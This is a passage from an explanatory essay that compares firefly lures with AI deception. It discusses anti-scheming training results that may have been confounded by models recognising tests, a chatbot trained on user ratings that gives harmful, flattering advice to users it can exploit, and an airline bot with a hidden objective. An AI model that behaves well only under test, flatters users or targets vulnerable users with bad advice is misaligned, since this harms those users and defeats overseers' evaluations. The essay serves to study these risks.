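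Contradictory replies also don't always mean that the model knows one of them is false. Smith and colleagues point out that a prompt can change what a model appears to believe, so it may be answering honestly both times. To help tell the difference, a tester can ask the same factual question in both contexts without giving the model anything to gain, or tell the user the truth beforehand and see whether the false reply disappears.

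The airline example is harder to classify. A recommendation normally means that the adviser thinks an option is better for the customer, and the chatbot without instructions consistently favoured the refund. On that reading, the voucher advice is misleading. But customers may expect an airline's website to promote what suits the airline, much as an experienced *Photinus* male may expect some lures. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues that suggests people are less wary than this. Advisers with a hidden objective made participants' odds of choosing the worse option five to eight times higher, and participants still rated them as helpful.

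### When the test is the cue

The sign that changes a model's behaviour may also be evidence that someone is testing it. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI systems, and OpenAI published a study of this problem, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. In their tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

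The improvement is hard to interpret because the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. Some of the fall may therefore have occurred because the models became better at recognising tests, and the rate in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4 per cent. Smith and colleagues cite the study as evidence that current training does not eliminate scheming.

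If a model behaves badly only when nothing suggests a test, random sampling won't reveal the behaviour, however many prompts are used, as long as the model can recognise them as tests. Paired prompts, one resembling a test and the other ordinary work, can help if the second is convincing. Lloyd had a similar difficulty with *Photuris*, whose females mostly ignored artificial patterns in cages but answered his flashlight in the field. The cage presumably disturbed the females, whereas a model can read its instructions and infer their purpose. In both cases, the absence of a behaviour in the laboratory may be poor evidence that it won't occur elsewhere.

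### Two switches

The therapy chatbot and a mated *Photuris* female both give some receivers a reliable signal and others a harmful one. They differ in how they switch between the two signals and in why receivers respond.

| | *Photuris* female | Therapy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What cues the switch | Whether she has mated, and the male's flash pattern | What the profile or conversation reveals about the user |
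| What produced it | Natural selection over many generations | A few rounds of training on simulated ratings |
| How receivers can adapt | Selection can favour more cautious males | People can warn one another, and developers can change the training |
| Whose reliability makes the false signal work | Mainly that of *Photinus* females | Partly the chatbot's own |

Mating changes the female firefly for some time, whereas the chatbot uses the same trained network for dependent and independent users and can switch its behavior as quickly as users arrive. The chatbot's training is a closer parallel to mating, since both change how the sender responds to later signals.

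The firefly and the chatbot also benefit from different responses. A *Photuris* female benefits when a male comes close enough to catch, whatever happens to him afterwards. Training rewarded the chatbot when the user approved of the conversation, so it favoured harmful replies that users still liked when they gave their rating. A male that escapes a lure has encountered a predator, but a user who has received bad advice may leave satisfied and have no reason to complain.

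This makes it harder for users to adapt by themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. After training, the model's approval of posters who were at fault rose by 11 percentage points when they asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no request. Deleting a stored profile might help with a chatbot that relies on it, but it would not have been enough against the model that could identify gameable users after two messages. People can defend themselves in one way that fireflies can't, by comparing the replies they get with those that others get to the same question.

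The lure works because it imitates the signals of *Photinus* females, whereas a chatbot can build trust through its own good advice. Suppose a user gains 1 by following good advice and loses 10 by following harmful advice. If the 2 per cent of users who are gameable always get harmful advice and the rest always get good advice, the average user gains 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78 by following it. Someone who knows only the chatbot's overall record therefore has good reason to trust it, but a gameable user who does so loses 10.

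With these numbers, trusting the chatbot does users more harm than good on average once more than about 9 per cent of them get harmful advice. The false signals remain credible because they are rare. The capuchin in Skyrms and Barrett's model also had to keep its lies rare, but a single listening monkey heard both the true and false alarms and could learn from them. With the chatbot, users who receive good advice build its reputation, which leads other users to trust harmful advice. A clean benchmark result adds to that reputation if the benchmark doesn't include the cue.

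This is an inference about real users, since the simulated users did not decide whom to trust based on a chatbot's record. A chatbot can also benefit from trust that others have earned, as the firefly does. A user may follow a therapy chatbot's advice on the first evening because it sounds like a therapist, and human therapists have given people reason to listen to someone who speaks that way. But a chatbot has more to lose than *Photuris* because users can also judge it by its own record. If customers learn that a chatbot has confirmed bookings it never made, they have reason to doubt its true confirmations too.
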